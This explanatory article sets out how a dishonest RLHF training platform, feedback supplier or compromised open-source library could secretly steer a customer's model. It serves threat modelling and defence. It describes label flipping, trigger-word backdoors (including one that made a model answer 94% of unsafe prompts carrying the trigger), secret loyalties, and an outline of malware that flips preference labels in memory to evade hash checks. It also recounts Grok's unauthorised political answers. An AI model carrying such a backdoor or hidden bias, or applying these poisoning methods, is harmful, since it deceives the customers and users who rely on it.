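# Dishonest RLHF services: how a training or feedback provider could secretly steer a customer's model

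## How a model is trained on human preferences, and who does the work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, to produce answers that score highly under a model of human preferences. Developers use it to train behavior that is hard to write down as rules, such as using the right tone, being helpful and refusing requests when appropriate. The method became widely known after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

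Many organisations that want a model trained this way rely on others for part of the work. They may send their data to a company that runs the training, install training software that somebody else wrote, or buy the human judgements from a supplier. Each of these providers could alter its part of the process to make the finished model behave in ways that serve its own ends. A dishonest RLHF service does this without telling the customer, meaning the person or organisation that wants the model and relies on the provider. What a provider could do depends on which step of the training it controls.

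### From a judgement to a score

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions. Developers first train a base model on large amounts of text, and it only continues whatever text it receives. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook, compares how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave the name, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and other stray topics. Tülu 3 405B, a model trained further with RLHF and other methods, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The first step towards that behaviour is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on examples of questions with good answers.

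The next step is to collect judgements. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another AI model marks the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference pair. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen answer describes morning cloud and gives a high of 68°F and a low of 57°F. The rejected answer is only that it is not particularly cold.

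The main reason for collecting preferences as comparisons is that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't yet write the better one themselves. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes interfaces that record finer judgements, including an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. He says almost everyone reduces these judgements to chosen and rejected before training. If an annotator ranks four answers, the ranking yields six pairs.

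Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually a language model itself, adapted to put out a number instead of text. The link between scores and judgements is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

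This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Suppose the reward model scores the detailed weather answer at 3.0 and the vague one at 0.8. The gap is 2.2, exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, and 1 divided by 1.11 is about 0.90, so the model predicts that people would prefer the detailed answer about 90% of the time. If the gap were zero, the prediction would be 50%. Adding 100 to both scores wouldn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

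Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded judgements become as probable as possible under this formula. The calculation ignores who made each judgement and why. The scores are rough even when everyone is honest. Lambert points out that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else, and that people's preferences shift with how a question is framed and even while they are labelling. A customer can therefore expect some pairs to look wrong, which makes deliberate errors harder to spot.

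### From a score to a trained model

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle repeats many times.

The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases its scores too hard drifts into answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training seeks the highest average value, over prompts and the answers given to them, of:

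reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement.

If training reached the exact optimum, a reward gap between two answers would multiply their relative odds by exp(gap/β). With a gap of 2.2 and β at 2, the odds of the detailed weather answer over the vague one would be about three times what they were in the starting model. With β at 0.1, the factor would be exp(22), which is more than three billion. Real training stops well short of that, but a low β still gives the reward model a great deal of influence over the trained model. The penalty restrains wanted and unwanted changes alike, so it offers little protection against a reward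 model that somebody has tampered with.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same relationship in reverse. It calculates the reward gap between two answers from how far the language model's probability for each has moved from the starting model's. It then puts that gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

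RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct, for example in mathematics. Developers usually still use preference training when no such check exists, and the customer then has to rely on the preference judgements.

### Hosted services

According to The RLHF Book, a large industry sells RLHF training and related methods because nobody can write an exact recipe for every need. Preference training also takes more computing, data and time than simple fine-tuning.

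In the most complete form of outsourcing, the customer sends its own preference pairs to a platform operator, the party that runs the training service. Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company still offered in late 2026, describes a typical job. The customer uploads a file in which each line contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a non-preferred answer. The customer also names a base model and may set β, which defaults to 0.1. Together AI then trains the model with DPO.

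The customer can follow three measures during or after the run:

- the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher reward
- the KL divergence from the starting model
- the log probabilities of the preferred and non-preferred answers.

All of these figures come from the operator's own systems.

What the customer receives at the end of training depends on who owns the base model. Together AI works with models whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, are public. Its *Deploy a fine-tuned model* explains that a customer can download the complete trained weights or copies from intermediate points in the run. If the job trains only an adapter, a small add-on to the base model, the customer can download the adapter alone. The customer can also leave the model on Together AI's servers and pay by the minute. Stanford's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) says downloading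 the model benefits privacy, since users can train in the cloud and then run the model on local machines.

Google sells a similar service for its own Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a training file can contain up to 10 million text examples and be up to 1 GB in size. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owners of proprietary models such as GPT and Gemini keep the parameters confidential, so customers must both train and use the tuned model in the owner's cloud. Customers access it through an API, an interface for sending requests to the provider's servers. Microsoft also published a guide to running DPO jobs through its Foundry service in February 2026.

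OpenAI is leaving this market. It closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new organisations in May 2026 and tightened the conditions for existing ones in July. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* gives 6 January 2027 as the last date eligible customers can start a training job. Customers' existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

OpenAI's service chooses β by default, so the customer doesn't need to know how strongly the preference pairs will affect the model. OpenAI also tests each finished model in 13 safety categories, reports the results and blocks models that fail. These tests protect against customers who train a harmful model, but because OpenAI runs them itself, they give the customer no independent evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

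Together AI, Google and OpenAI all offer DPO, so their customers get no reward model to examine. Thinking Machines' hosted training service, Tinker, by contrast, can be used to train a separate reward model. The *Tinker Cookbook*, the company's collection of code for the service, includes a recipe for supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against it. Customers write or adapt the training script while Tinker runs the heavy computation, so they see more of the process than they would if they only uploaded a file. They can also download the weights.

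### Open-source libraries

A customer with its own computers can do the whole job in-house, using a free software library for the difficult parts. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025), which presents an experimental attack on this kind of tool, lists TRL, OpenRLHF, trlX and RL4LMs as examples. When the paper was written, TRL had been downloaded more than 8 million times and OpenRLHF more than 24,000 times. Download counts include repeat and automated installations, so they are a poor measure of how many organisations use these libraries.

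In this arrangement, the customer keeps the preference pairs, the reward model, the final weights and the full logs on its own machines. The outside party can influence training through its code, which reads every pair before training begins and could alter the pairs. Anyone can inspect open-source code, which is an advantage over a hosted service. But these libraries are meant to let people run RLHF without deep expertise in the algorithms, and such users may not recognise a harmful step if they see one.

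### Suppliers of judgements

The customer may instead run the training itself and buy the judgements from another company, the feedback provider. *Alignment-as-a-service*, an older post from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, lists Scale AI, Surge AI, Invisible, Prolific and Toloka among these providers. Sacra's *Surge Displacing Scale in RLHF*, a page of investor research, still treated Scale and Surge as the main rivals in mid-2026 and says that the leading AI laboratories now spread their work across several vendors. Labelbox is another current supplier. Its *Human preference signal for evaluating LLMs inside Vertex AI* describes a service in which Google Cloud customers set criteria and receive graded judgements from experts, although the service's stated purpose is to evaluate models, not train them.

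The customer gives the provider prompts, usually the answers to compare, and instructions on how to judge them. These instructions can run to many pages, and outsiders normally don't see them. The provider returns labelled pairs, sometimes with extra information such as how often the annotators agreed, and never handles the model's weights.

Lambert says a typical contract is worth about $500,000 and that buyers throw out much of the first batches while the two sides settle what they want. In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, he reports hearing several times of suppliers failing to deliver the agreed data. Bad or missing data is therefore an ordinary commercial problem, so a buyer who finds a poor batch has little reason to suspect sabotage.

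The judge can also be an AI model. The customer sends it the prompt and the two answers and receives a verdict. Whoever runs the judging model is then the feedback provider.

| Arrangement | What the customer hands over | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted DPO on an open-weight model (Together AI) | Preference pairs, choice of base model, settings | Weights or an adapter, intermediate copies, training measures; no reward model |
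| Hosted DPO on a proprietary model (Google Cloud, OpenAI) | Preference pairs, choice of base model, settings | Access through an API only; from OpenAI, safety test results; no reward model |
| Hosted training run from the customer's script (Tinker) | Training data and instructions for each step | Downloadable weights; a reward model if the script trains one |
| Open-source library (TRL, OpenRLHF) | Nothing | Everything: reward model, weights and logs |
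| Supplier of judgements (Surge AI, Scale AI) | Prompts, usually answers, and labelling instructions | Labelled pairs, sometimes agreement figures |

One project can combine several of these. A company might buy judgements from a supplier, clean them with a library and upload them to a hosted service. If the finished model behaves oddly, the cause could lie with the supplier, the library, the hosted service or the company itself.

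### Terms for tampering and for checking data

Data poisoning means altering, adding or selecting training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. The definition includes selection because a provider can steer the model even if every label is correct, for example by leaving out the pairs that would have taught the model to criticise a certain product.

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. In the weather example, the file would record the vague answer as the better one. The reward model gave that outcome a probability of only 10%, so the flipped pair produces a large error. Training pushes the gap between the two scores about nine times as hard as it would have with the honest label, and in the opposite direction. If people prefer the detailed kind of answer 90% of the time and the attacker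 flips every such pair, the gap that fits the data changes from 2.2 to −2.2. The text of both answers is unchanged, so a search for strange content would find nothing. DPO learns from the same labels without a reward model, so a flipped pair also pushes its training in the wrong direction.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for testing safety during fine-tuning, note that casual safety checks can miss such triggers. In their work, the attacker is a user who uploads poisoned data to an honest service. A dishonest platform operator that holds the weights has more options, because it could add a backdoor through extra training and leave the customer's file untouched.

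A hash commitment is a short string of characters, computed from a file of any size and published in advance, that reveals any later change to the file. Swapping even one pair of labels produces a different string. A customer can compute the string for its preference file before uploading the file and send the result to the operator. If a dispute arises, both sides can check whether the file the operator presents is the one the customer supplied.

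A matching fingerprint does not prove that the operator trained on that file, since the operator could train on a different file and keep an untouched copy of the original to show. Jin and colleagues therefore have the operator commit to fingerprints of the model's internal state at many points during the run. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran, can later recompute a sample of the steps.

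## Who the attacker is

A provider is a dishonest RLHF service if it meets three conditions:

- It has legitimate access to the training process, because the customer hired it, installed its software or bought judgements from it.
- It pursues an aim for the model's behaviour that the customer hasn't agreed to.
- It conceals this from the customer.

If one of these is missing, the customer has a different problem. An attacker without legitimate access is an intruder, who first has to get past passwords, firewalls and other ordinary security. A dishonest provider doesn't have to, because the customer sends it the preference pairs. An access log may look the same whether the provider opens the file to train on it or to tamper with it.

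A provider that pursues only what the customer asked for isn't an attacker, even if it is secretive. For example, a training company may keep its data-cleaning methods secret, and customers accept this kind of secrecy when they buy the service.

If the provider is open about its aim, the customer can refuse the service. For example, a company could announce that every model it trains will recommend the company's own cloud storage, so customers would know this before they signed up.

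The attacker's aim must also concern how the model behaves. Jin and colleagues describe providers that cheat to save money. In one of their examples, a customer pays for three passes over 100,000 samples and gets one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the training. A provider might also start from a cheaper base model than the one in the contract. The customer would struggle to detect either trick, but both are fraud over the amount or quality of the work, and the provider has no interest in what the model ends up doing.

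### The possible attackers

Five kinds of party could be behind an attack. The motives and costs in this table are inferred from what each party could gain or lose.

| Attacker | Access | Plausible motive | What it can change | Cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform operator, as a company | Preference pairs, training code, weights and logs; often the running model too | Favouring its own or a partner's products; weakening a competitor's model | The data, the training run, the finished model and the measures the customer sees | Loss of customers across the whole business; lawsuits |
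| Employee of the operator | Whatever the job requires, sometimes more | Grievance, bribery or political conviction | A customer's data, code or weights, if colleagues don't notice | Dismissal; a lawsuit or prosecution |
| Outsider who alters an open-source platform | Whatever the altered code can read on the customer's machines | Money, espionage or support for a cause | The training of anyone who installs the altered version | Removal of the code; little else if the attacker stays anonymous |
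| Feedback provider | Prompts, answers and labelling instructions | Favouring a product, an owner or another client | Labels and the selection of pairs | Loss of contracts; lawsuits |
| State that compels one of the others | The same as the party it compels | Censorship, propaganda or espionage | The same as the party it compels | Diplomatic damage; the provider bears most of the commercial loss |

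The platform operator has the widest access. Entezami and Naseh suggest that an attacker could use an RLHF platform to promote or demote particular content, or to bias a model against particular brands, names or topics. An operator that sells other products or competes with its customers could profit from such a bias. But it would be risking its whole business to influence a few customers' models, so an attack by the operator seems most plausible where the gain is large or the chance of detection is very small.

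An operator that also hosts the finished model has a simpler option than tampering with the training. Jin and colleagues point out that it could alter the model's answers on their way to the customer, for example to steer the customer's decisions or spread misinformation. Tampering with the training matters more when the customer can download the weights, because the hidden behaviour then travels with the model to the customer's own machines.

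An employee can act against the wishes of both the employer and the customer. Jin and colleagues describe an employee who adds a backdoor to the training data and removes the added examples after training. Anyone who later inspects the data finds nothing wrong, and the customer can't detect the behaviour without knowing the trigger. An employee could also try to give the model a secret loyalty (discussed in a later section), which is a hidden tendency to serve the interests of one person or group.

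Two companies have publicly blamed individuals for tampering with their AI systems. One is ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which sued a former doctoral intern surnamed Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that Tian tampered with an internal training project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. ByteDance dismissed Tian that August and said the tampering had disrupted a research project but no official projects. Tian did not immediately respond to questions for The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

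The other company is xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and Grok began giving political answers about "white genocide". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and had blamed an individual for a similar incident that February. Newsday reported that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its code review. The company promised to publish its system prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

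If the companies' accounts are right, one person with access was able to disrupt a training project at ByteDance, and another was able to get past code review at xAI. Neither case involved a customer's model, and the Grok incident didn't involve training. Grok's answers were public and strange enough that people noticed quickly. A subtle bias in one customer's private model would be much less likely to attract attention.

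An outsider who alters an open-source platform has no agreement with the customer. The access still counts as legitimate here because the customer chooses to install the software and lets it read the preference pairs. Entezami and Naseh treat this attacker and the builder of a malicious platform as one threat because both run their own code on the customer's data. The outsider can't know in advance who will install the software, so the code has to identify useful targets and leave everyone else's training alone. The next section covers the LiteLLM, Mercor and PyTorch Lightning incidents, which involved compromised software.

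An attacker may need access to only a fraction of the model. In some forms of decentralised training, several participants each hold some of the model's layers on their own computers. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, split Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, into four parts and gave the attacker only the second, where the attacker could not directly see the prompts or the answers.

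Before the joint training began, the attacker took a copy of the base model and trained only the second part, so that the model would answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. The attacker then calculated the resulting change in the weights. During the joint training, which used conversations about finance, the attacker added a tenth of that change every 25 steps until it had added all of it.

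The finished model answered 94% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a cleanly trained model. After more safety training, the trigger still worked on about 60% of them. When the attacker added the whole change at the start instead, the safety training erased it. Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model and only supervised fine-tuning, but they expect the attack to work with reinforcement learning too.

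A feedback provider never handles the weights, so it can influence the model only through the labels and the choice of pairs. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), AI companies often share proprietary data and prototype products with their labelling provider. A dishonest provider could use this information to decide which labels to change.

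A state could put pressure on any of these parties. For example, it might order a provider to make a customer's model avoid a political subject. If the order also required secrecy, a previously honest provider would meet all three conditions. Fear of losing customers would deter the provider less than usual, because it would also face a penalty for refusing. This case is hypothetical, and how easily a state could do this depends on where the provider operates and which laws apply to it.

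### When the customer is the attacker

Much of the research on the security of fine-tuning services studies the opposite case, in which the customer is the attacker and uploads harmful examples while the provider tries to keep the model safe. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which training on ten harmful examples undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service.

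In Zhang and colleagues' version of the threat, the attacker can upload data and start a training job but can't change the model's architecture or the training method. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker likewise controls only the uploaded data. The same roles appear in *SLDR* (2026), where the provider has full access to the weights, and in *Surgery* (2026), where the provider is fully responsible for safety. *Token Buncher* (2025) applies this threat to reinforcement learning, including hosted services such as Tinker and Amazon Bedrock.

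These studies assume that the provider is honest and that the defender controls the model, so they are less useful to a customer who doubts the provider. A customer who tunes a proprietary model never sees the weights or runs the training, and so can't use most of these defences.

Several of the defences also require the provider to change what the model learns from the customer's data. Zhang and colleagues describe one, SafeTune, that mixes safety examples into that data. Another, BackdoorAlign, adds a secret trigger to safety examples so that including the trigger in a prompt activates the model's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues' own method removes the parts of each training update that conflict with safety. A dishonest provider could use much the same techniques for its own ends. Evidence that a provider intervened in the training is therefore not enough to show that it was dishonest.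 The customer also needs to know why the provider intervened and whether it disclosed the intervention.

### Single annotators and users

A malicious annotator may meet all three conditions on a small scale, but controls only their own ratings. If 50 annotators share the work equally, each supplies 2% of the labels. The feedback provider can compare one person's ratings with everyone else's and discard them if they look wrong. When the provider itself is dishonest, the customer loses this protection, because the provider decides who rates what, which ratings to keep and what the final file contains.

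Ordinary users have even less control. Some companies collect preferences from the people who use their chatbots. Entezami and Naseh discuss 2024 work by Bocheng Chen and colleagues in which attackers pose as regular users and put trigger words into their prompts. These attackers can influence only the feedback that the company happens to collect from them.

Entezami and Naseh criticise several other studies of poisoned preferences, including work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr on malicious annotators, because such studies often assume that the attacker can access the entire preference dataset, which may not hold in practice. This objection is fair if the attacker is one annotator, but a platform operator or feedback provider has access to the entire dataset as part of the job. The results of those studies may therefore apply better to a dishonest provider than to the attackers they describe.

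### Cases that test the definition

Some providers publish their content policies. OpenAI blocks tuned models that fail its safety tests, and *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) cites published guidance on such checks from OpenAI and Microsoft. A provider that tells customers it will add safety examples to their data is not hiding anything, even if some customers would prefer it didn't add them.

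Vague policies are harder to judge. A promise of "appropriate safety measures" would not cover a change that makes the model more favorable to the provider's political allies. A reasonable test is whether a customer could have predicted the change from the policy.

**Careless raters.** People who click at random to finish sooner aren't trying to steer the model, so they aren't attackers. A feedback provider that knows about the poor work and hides it is cheating on quality, much like the operator that skimps on training.

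A model can also get worse without anyone being careless. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on harmless examples of database queries. After 20 passes over the data, it failed to refuse 45% of malicious instructions, up from 1.5%. A drop in safety after tuning therefore gives a customer only weak evidence of sabotage.

A company might offer an AI model as a judge without realising that the model prefers answers that recommend the company's own products. Suppose this preference has the same effect as adding 0.5 to the reward of any such answer. If two answers are otherwise equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), so the judge would pick the one with the recommendation about 62% of the time. The customer's model would learn the same preference.

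An unintended bias harms the customer as much as a deliberate one of the same size, but it isn't an attack as long as the company doesn't know about it. If the company finds the bias and keeps quiet because it helps sales, it meets the definition from then on, since it now has an aim and is hiding it.

The distinction matters because the customer can report an accidental bias and expect the company to fix it. A deliberate attacker may have designed the bias to get past the customer's tests, and could respond to a complaint by hiding it better.

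### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A customer's competitor can also own part of the provider. In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the best-known suppliers of human judgements. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the stake carries no voting rights. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on its AI models but stayed on Scale's board.

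Several of Scale's customers compete with Meta. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, the largest of them, planned to cut ties with Scale. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft was also backing away, and one source said xAI wanted to leave. Days later, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale.

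The deal was not the only reason. Google had been trying to spread its work across more suppliers for over a year. OpenAI said it had started winding down its work with Scale before the investment because it needed more specialised data.

Five unnamed sources told Reuters that AI companies competing with Meta were worried that working with Scale could expose their research priorities and plans to Meta. Reuters reported no allegation that Scale had altered anyone's labels, but a labelling supplier has the access to corrupt a customer's data as well as pass it on.

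Scale rejected the concerns. In a statement on Scale's website, *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information, and that directors would recuse themselves where necessary to manage conflicts of interest. In the South China Morning Post's *Scale AI CEO stresses start-up's independence after Meta deal* (2025), Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said Meta had "no preferential access" to anything. Scale also pointed to outside security tests and certifications. These may reassure a customer worried about leaks, but they are little evidence that the labels are honest.

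Scale had legitimate access to its customers' data, and Meta's investment gave Scale a possible reason to act against Meta's rivals. This is a conflict of interest, but nothing in this reporting suggests that Scale acted against them.

Some customers still left, and Scale's competitors benefited. Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing, told Reuters that neutrality had become essential for a supplier, though his company stood to gain if customers agreed. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, said many AI laboratories now wanted to hire their own labellers to keep their data secure. A laboratory that does this removes the outside feedback provider as a possible attacker, but then has to watch its own staff.

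Scale survived losing customers. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* says that several long-time customers stopped working with Scale after the deal and that the company reportedly cut 14% of its workforce about a month later. It also cites a projection that Scale's revenue will pass $1 billion in 2026, helped by work for large businesses and government agencies. Scale's applications business is on track to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Dina (2026) in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*. A supplier caught altering labels would probably fare much worse than Scale did. But a provider with other lines of business may be able to absorb the loss of its training customers, so the threat of losing them would deter it less.

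## Compromised training software: incidents and safeguards

A customer who runs RLHF in-house with a free library has to trust the library's code. An outsider who wants to exploit that trust must first get altered code onto the customer's machines. In March and April 2026, attackers did this with two widely used Python packages, LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning.

Developers install both packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site for free software that also hosts RLHF libraries such as TRL and OpenRLHF. Anyone with a project's publishing credentials can upload a new version, and the upload doesn't have to match the project's public source code. A developer who installs a package without naming a version normally gets the newest one.

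### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM connects applications to different companies' AI services. It isn't training software, but many other AI tools install it automatically as a component.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, both published on 24 March. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code before each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say their release system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up one that attackers had already altered. Every step of the release process shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets intended for other steps, including long-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI. The attackers used these credentials to upload the two versions directly,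 without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

The added code searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. The security company SOCRadar (2026) points out that this file ran even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

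LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI runs the site and also reports that the first complaint came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems.

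Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. One organisation can download a package many times in a day, so this figure is not a count of victims. People who had stayed on an older version were not affected, nor were those who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle with fixed versions of its components. In August, SOCRadar put the number of exposed organisations at more than 2,500, but that covers the whole campaign, which began with Trivy several days before the LiteLLM attack.

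### The breach at Mercor

One of the victims was Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to help train AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Business Insider reported that contractors on a Mercor project for Meta compared models and judged which was better, so Mercor acts as a feedback provider in at least some of its work.

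Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (25 June 2026) told the company's contractors that the LiteLLM malware had let an intruder into some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. PyPI had quarantined the two malicious LiteLLM versions on 24 March, but removing a package doesn't cancel the passwords it has already stolen. SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on computer systems, relayed a report that the intruder entered with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network.

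It is less clear what the intruder took. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Fortune mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor's notice concerns the contractors' personal information and doesn't confirm or rule out either claim.

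Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, relaying a report by Wired, describes the pause as indefinite. Investors seem to have been less worried. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation, even though it had lost its work for Meta because of the breach.

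Meta's exposure came from a scanner used by a library that a supplier relied on. Meta could have checked every package on its own computers and still been exposed.

### The PyTorch Lightning releases of April 2026

On 30 April 2026, attackers published two compromised versions (2.6.2 and 2.6.3) of PyTorch Lightning, a package developers use to write and run training code. Lightning AI, which maintains the package, confirmed the compromise in an advisory that is also listed in OSV, a public database of software flaws, as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). The company said the code appeared to steal credentials. When it updated the advisory on 12 May, it was still investigating how the attackers had got in.

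*Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* (Costa, 2026), written for the security company Safety, gives the most detailed account of the incident. Costa concluded that somebody had used valid publishing credentials outside Lightning AI's normal release process. The project's GitHub page showed no matching release, and the files had been built with a different version of Python than the previous release. The evidence doesn't show whether the attackers had stolen a publishing token, taken over a maintainer's account or broken into a maintainer's computer.

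The code ran as soon as a program loaded Lightning. It started a hidden background task, downloaded a program for running JavaScript and used it to collect credentials for GitHub, cloud services and other accounts. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026), the attackers could then use stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of the victims' projects.

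Lightning AI did not state in its advisory how long the malicious versions were available or how many people installed them. Costa says only that PyPI quarantined them within hours. Users download the package about 311,000 times on an ordinary day (Hopper, 2026, *Lightning Got Owned*), so even a few hours could have exposed many machines. The accounts also give different package names. The project publishes the package as both "lightning" and "pytorch-lightning". Costa found malicious versions only under "lightning", while the OSV entry lists "pytorch-lightning", so a customer should check for both.

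In both incidents, somebody also interfered with the warnings. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the project owner's account closed the public GitHub warning about LiteLLM and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. An account linked to Lightning closed a researcher's warning within about a minute and posted a mocking picture. A project's own page may therefore be a poor place to look for news of an attack while it is happening.

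### A weakness in verl

An attacker may not need to publish a malicious version of training software if the legitimate one contains a flaw. ByteDance's verl is a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, including RLHF. OSV's *GHSA-h57c-v2v3-5v3v* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-6878, in versions up to 0.7.1. The function that checks whether two mathematical answers are equal uses Python's "eval" command, which runs text as code. If an attacker can pass malicious text to the function, for example by planting it in a dataset, the customer's machine may run the attacker's code.

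The database rates the flaw as medium or low in severity, depending on the scale, because an attack would be difficult. A working exploit is public, and ByteDance didn't respond to the people who reported the flaw. The entry includes no report of an actual attack. The flaw is in the part of the software that grades answers during training, so an attacker who got code running there might be able to change the grades.

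### What the attackers could have done instead

The malicious code in the LiteLLM and Lightning releases stole credentials. The incidents show that outsiders can run code on the machines of people who train models, but none of these accounts reports that an attacker altered anyone's preference data or training run. Social Media Today wrote that the Mercor breach "could have compromised data integrity", but did not report that it had.

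The Lightning malware looked for passwords, but with small changes it could have altered training data instead. It ran inside any training script that loaded the package, and Python allows code in a running program to replace the program's other functions. The malware could have waited for the script to read a preference file, then flipped the labels in memory on pairs that mention a certain company. The file on the disk would not have changed, so its hash would still have matched.

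An attacker can also use stolen credentials. If a stolen cloud password lets its holder change files as well as read them, the attacker can replace the preference data weeks later, even after the customer has removed the malicious package. Similarly, an intruder who could edit files at a supplier such as Mercor, and not just download them, could have changed labels before delivery. Mercor didn't say in its notice whether its intruder had that kind of access.

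The attackers probably preferred credentials because credentials are valuable whoever the victim is. Altering a model is useful only if the attacker has a particular aim that involves the victim's model. Such attackers are probably rarer, but they would be harder to catch. People noticed both 2026 attacks within hours, and in each the malware was sending data to outside servers. Code that only swapped labels wouldn't need to contact an outside server, so it could stay in place much longer.

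### Controlling which code gets installed

The simplest safeguard is to pin the software, which means telling the installer to accept only a named version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time of the attack had no pin. It recommends a lock file, which lists every package the project needs, including the indirect ones, with a hash of each. The installer then rejects any file that doesn't match its hash, a protection that a plain list of version numbers doesn't give.

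Pinning doesn't help if the customer pins a malicious version, so the riskiest moment is the update. PyPI therefore suggests waiting before installing new releases, for example by setting the installer to ignore anything published in the last three days. That would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions, which were available for two and a half hours, and both malicious Lightning versions. But waiting works only if somebody else finds the malicious code first, and code that quietly flips labels might easily go unnoticed for three days. Waiting also delays fixes (a customer who stays on verl 0.7.1 keeps its flaw), so PyPI advises letting urgent security updates through.

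A signed release lets the customer check who published a file. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, and PyPI supports attestations, signed records that link a package to the process that built it. Lightning AI's torchmetrics package has an attestation identifying the exact version of the source code the release was built from. The company's Lightning package had none before or during the attack, so users had no reason to find a missing attestation suspicious.

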